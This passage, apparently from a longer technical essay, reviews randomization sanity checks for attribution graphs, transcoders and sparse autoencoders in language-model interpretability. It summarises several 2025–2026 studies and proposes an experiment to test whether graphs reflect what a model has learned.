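Most of the saliency methods that fail randomization tests alter the backward calculation. An attribution graph also alters it, by stopping the gradient at the MLPs and freezing attention and normalization. But Sixt and colleagues' proof that explanations converge requires a product of matrices with no negative entries, and the edges don't meet that condition. Attention weights are never negative, but the matrices they multiply have entries of both signs, as do the encoder and decoder vectors. The calculation also keeps negative values instead of setting them to zero. The known cause of the failure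 is therefore absent, but this doesn't prove that edges over many layers stay distinct.

The influence scores used for pruning are closer to the saliency methods that fail the randomization test. They ignore the signs of edges, so a node's influence passes back to its inputs in proportion to the size of their edges. Many relevance methods use nearly the same rule.

Suppose one logit takes 90% of its input from feature A and 10% from feature B, while another takes 10% from A and 90% from B. An earlier feature X supplies 60% of A's input and 50% of B's. X's influence on the first logit is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, and its influence on the second is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. A's influence differs by 80 percentage points between the two logits, but X's differs by only 8.

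If X activates A but suppresses B, the signed sums are 0.49 and −0.39, which shows that X promotes one logit and suppresses the other. Because pruning ignores these signs, it could keep much the same early nodes over long paths, regardless of the target or the weights in later layers.

Paths in real graphs may be too short for this convergence to matter much. In graphs for one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Palit and colleagues found that graphs for two different targets shared only about a quarter of their nodes, which is also evidence against strong convergence. A researcher could check this directly, without randomizing anything, by comparing the influence scores of early nodes for several output tokens.

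### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to include the query and key weights. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of three things: the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query), a matrix made from the head's query and key weights, and the residual stream at the position it may attend to (the key). Kamath and colleagues write each residual stream as a sum of SAE features, a bias and an error, and multiply out the terms. A pair of features contributes

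a(i) × a(j) × (decoder vector of i)ᵀ × W × (decoder vector of j)

where i is a feature at the query position, j is a feature at the key position and W is the head's matrix. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the rest of the product is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. Randomizing the head changes W and therefore these contributions, even if the attention pattern happens to stay the same.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge. The original graphs add all heads together, which can hide the important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on the word "banana" were strong inputs to both answers, but one set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and a different set did when it didn't. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and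 added a "red" one in the query inputs to these heads, the answer to the yellow question changed from "Yes" to "No".

Another prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with a second "Aunt". The original graph traced the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but could not show why the model attended to it. The new method showed that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the features for aunts' and uncles' names from the key inputs of the most relevant heads made the model predict common aunt names instead of "Sally".

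This lets the graph explain more of why heads attend where they do, but some gaps remain. The method explains the score for each position, but after the softmax, the attention each position gets depends on the scores at all positions. A head may therefore attend to one word because the scores for others fell. Error terms can also hide where important features came from. In a multiple-choice question, they obscured part of how the model had recognized the correct answer.

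The new graphs also treat MLPs differently. To separate the attention heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders. They computed gradients from one layer to the next, including through the MLPs, so randomizing an MLP would change these edges directly. But the edges now also depend on how the MLP's neurons respond to the particular input, which transcoders were meant to avoid. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions may be highly local to the prompt. A graph that is more sensitive to the model's weights may also be more fragile under small changes to the input.

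### Training a new dictionary on a random model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find apparently meaningful features in models that have learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained new SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each.

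| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Initial | The weights from before training began |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Random values with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Randomized, except embeddings | The same, but with the trained embeddings and unembedding |
| Control | The trained model, with new random noise in place of a token's embedding each time it appears |

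They then took 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each feature from the text that activated it most. To test a description, they showed the language model passages with some words marked and had it use the description to judge whether those words activated the feature.

In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomized models about equally well. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with SAEs trained on ten times as much text and got similar results.

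The features themselves were different. One feature from layer 20 of a fully randomized model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was "people or entities that possess or have authority over something". A reader who saw only this label in a graph might think the model had an abstract concept of ownership, when the feature only detected the text "Stark".

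To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. For the largest model, only the trained version had features that activated on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

A random network can produce readable features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. If an activation vector is the sum of a few token directions, multiplying it by any fixed matrix gives the sum of those directions, each transformed by the matrix. An SAE can then recover features for individual tokens. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make activations sparser, but they didn't establish which effect explains the results for Pythia.

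Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. A random network still carries information about which words it has read, so an SAE that finds word detectors may be describing the network correctly. They also discuss two earlier studies, one of single-layer transformers and one of models trained on chess games, in which trained and random models were easier to tell apart. They note that useful chess concepts may be less sparse than concepts in language, so the chess result may not apply to text.

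The experiment mainly shows that readable labels on an attribution graph are weak evidence that the graph describes something the model learned. A randomized model's graph would probably look different, with word detectors in every layer and few or no intermediate concepts, such as the "Texas" that links Dallas to Austin. But Heap and colleagues tested features from residual-stream SAEs, not transcoders or the connections between features. A transcoder for a random MLP has to learn an arbitrary mapping, which could be harder than reconstructing activations, as an SAE does.

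### Using a random dictionary on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, where the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns
- a soft-frozen decoder, where each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value
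- a frozen encoder, where the directions that determine when features activate stay random, but the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The table gives their results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The probing score measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

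| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the features were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen decoder and 90% for the trained SAE. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

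Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. However, they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which reconstructs the activations badly, while the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

The paper's own significance tests, across several SAE types and layers, also favour the trained SAEs, which did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs of each SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. On layer 19, all versions of the SAE in the table had editing scores between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing test could hardly distinguish them.

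The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because it can learn a substantial part of a true feature, and its encoder can learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder vector has almost no chance of starting close enough to a given true feature to reach it. But a vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

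When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, a vector's highest possible similarity to such a direction fell to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. This supports their main point that these two tests don't depend much on how closely the decoder vectors match real features. One reason may be the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 features, some will track the concept by chance, and the tests can use the best of them.

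Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose correct features they knew. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, and nearly all of those were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

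These results may not apply equally to transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on a language model built so that each MLP's output is the sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its decoder vectors had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity with the known vectors. This gives some reason to expect transcoders to find better features, although MLPs in ordinary models aren't built this way.

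A graph with a random dictionary would still match the model's outputs by construction, but its error nodes would probably be larger because the dictionary explains less variance. A target's input would probably also come from many weak edges instead of a few strong ones, because a random decoder vector has only a small dot product with most encoder vectors. The tests that Korznikov and colleagues used don't measure connections between features, so a graph might reveal a random dictionary that those tests miss.

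### A full test

An experiment on whole graphs could use Gemma-2-2B, which has public transcoders, and about 100 prompts that the model completes confidently. The kept-dictionary test would randomize the MLP, query-key and value-output weights of each layer separately, then randomize the whole model, working down from the output. Giving the new weights the same mean and variance as the old ones, as Heap and colleagues did, would keep the activations at a more realistic scale.

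Each graph should trace the original answer token, because a random model's most likely token would reveal the randomization immediately. At every step, the researcher would report:

- the change in the model's logits and activations
- the correlation between edge weights before and after, with their signs kept
- the weighted overlap of the graphs, separately for features above and below the randomized layer
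- the error nodes' share of the input and the size of the errors themselves
- how well the graph predicts the indirect effects of switching features off.

If only one MLP is randomized, the formula predicts no change in the features at or below its layer, so any change there would indicate a software fault. The formula can't predict how often the error share would alert a reader. To measure this, the researcher could set a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of graphs from the trained model and count how many graphs from randomized models it flags. If the cut-off missed many of them, a normal-looking error share would not show that the dictionary still fits the model.

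The other two tests need four new dictionaries: one trained on the randomized model, one with a frozen decoder, one with a frozen encoder, and an ordinary one trained on the same amount of text for comparison. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for a model of this size takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, so training all four would take about 840 hours.

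People who weren't told which dictionary or model had produced each graph would then try to identify the ones from the ordinary trained model and dictionary. They would see the graphs with the output tokens hidden, once with feature labels and once without. If they could identify the graphs only from the error nodes, the readable part of a graph would be poor evidence of what the model had learned. If they could also identify them from the connections between features, the graphs would contain information that current tests of individual features miss.
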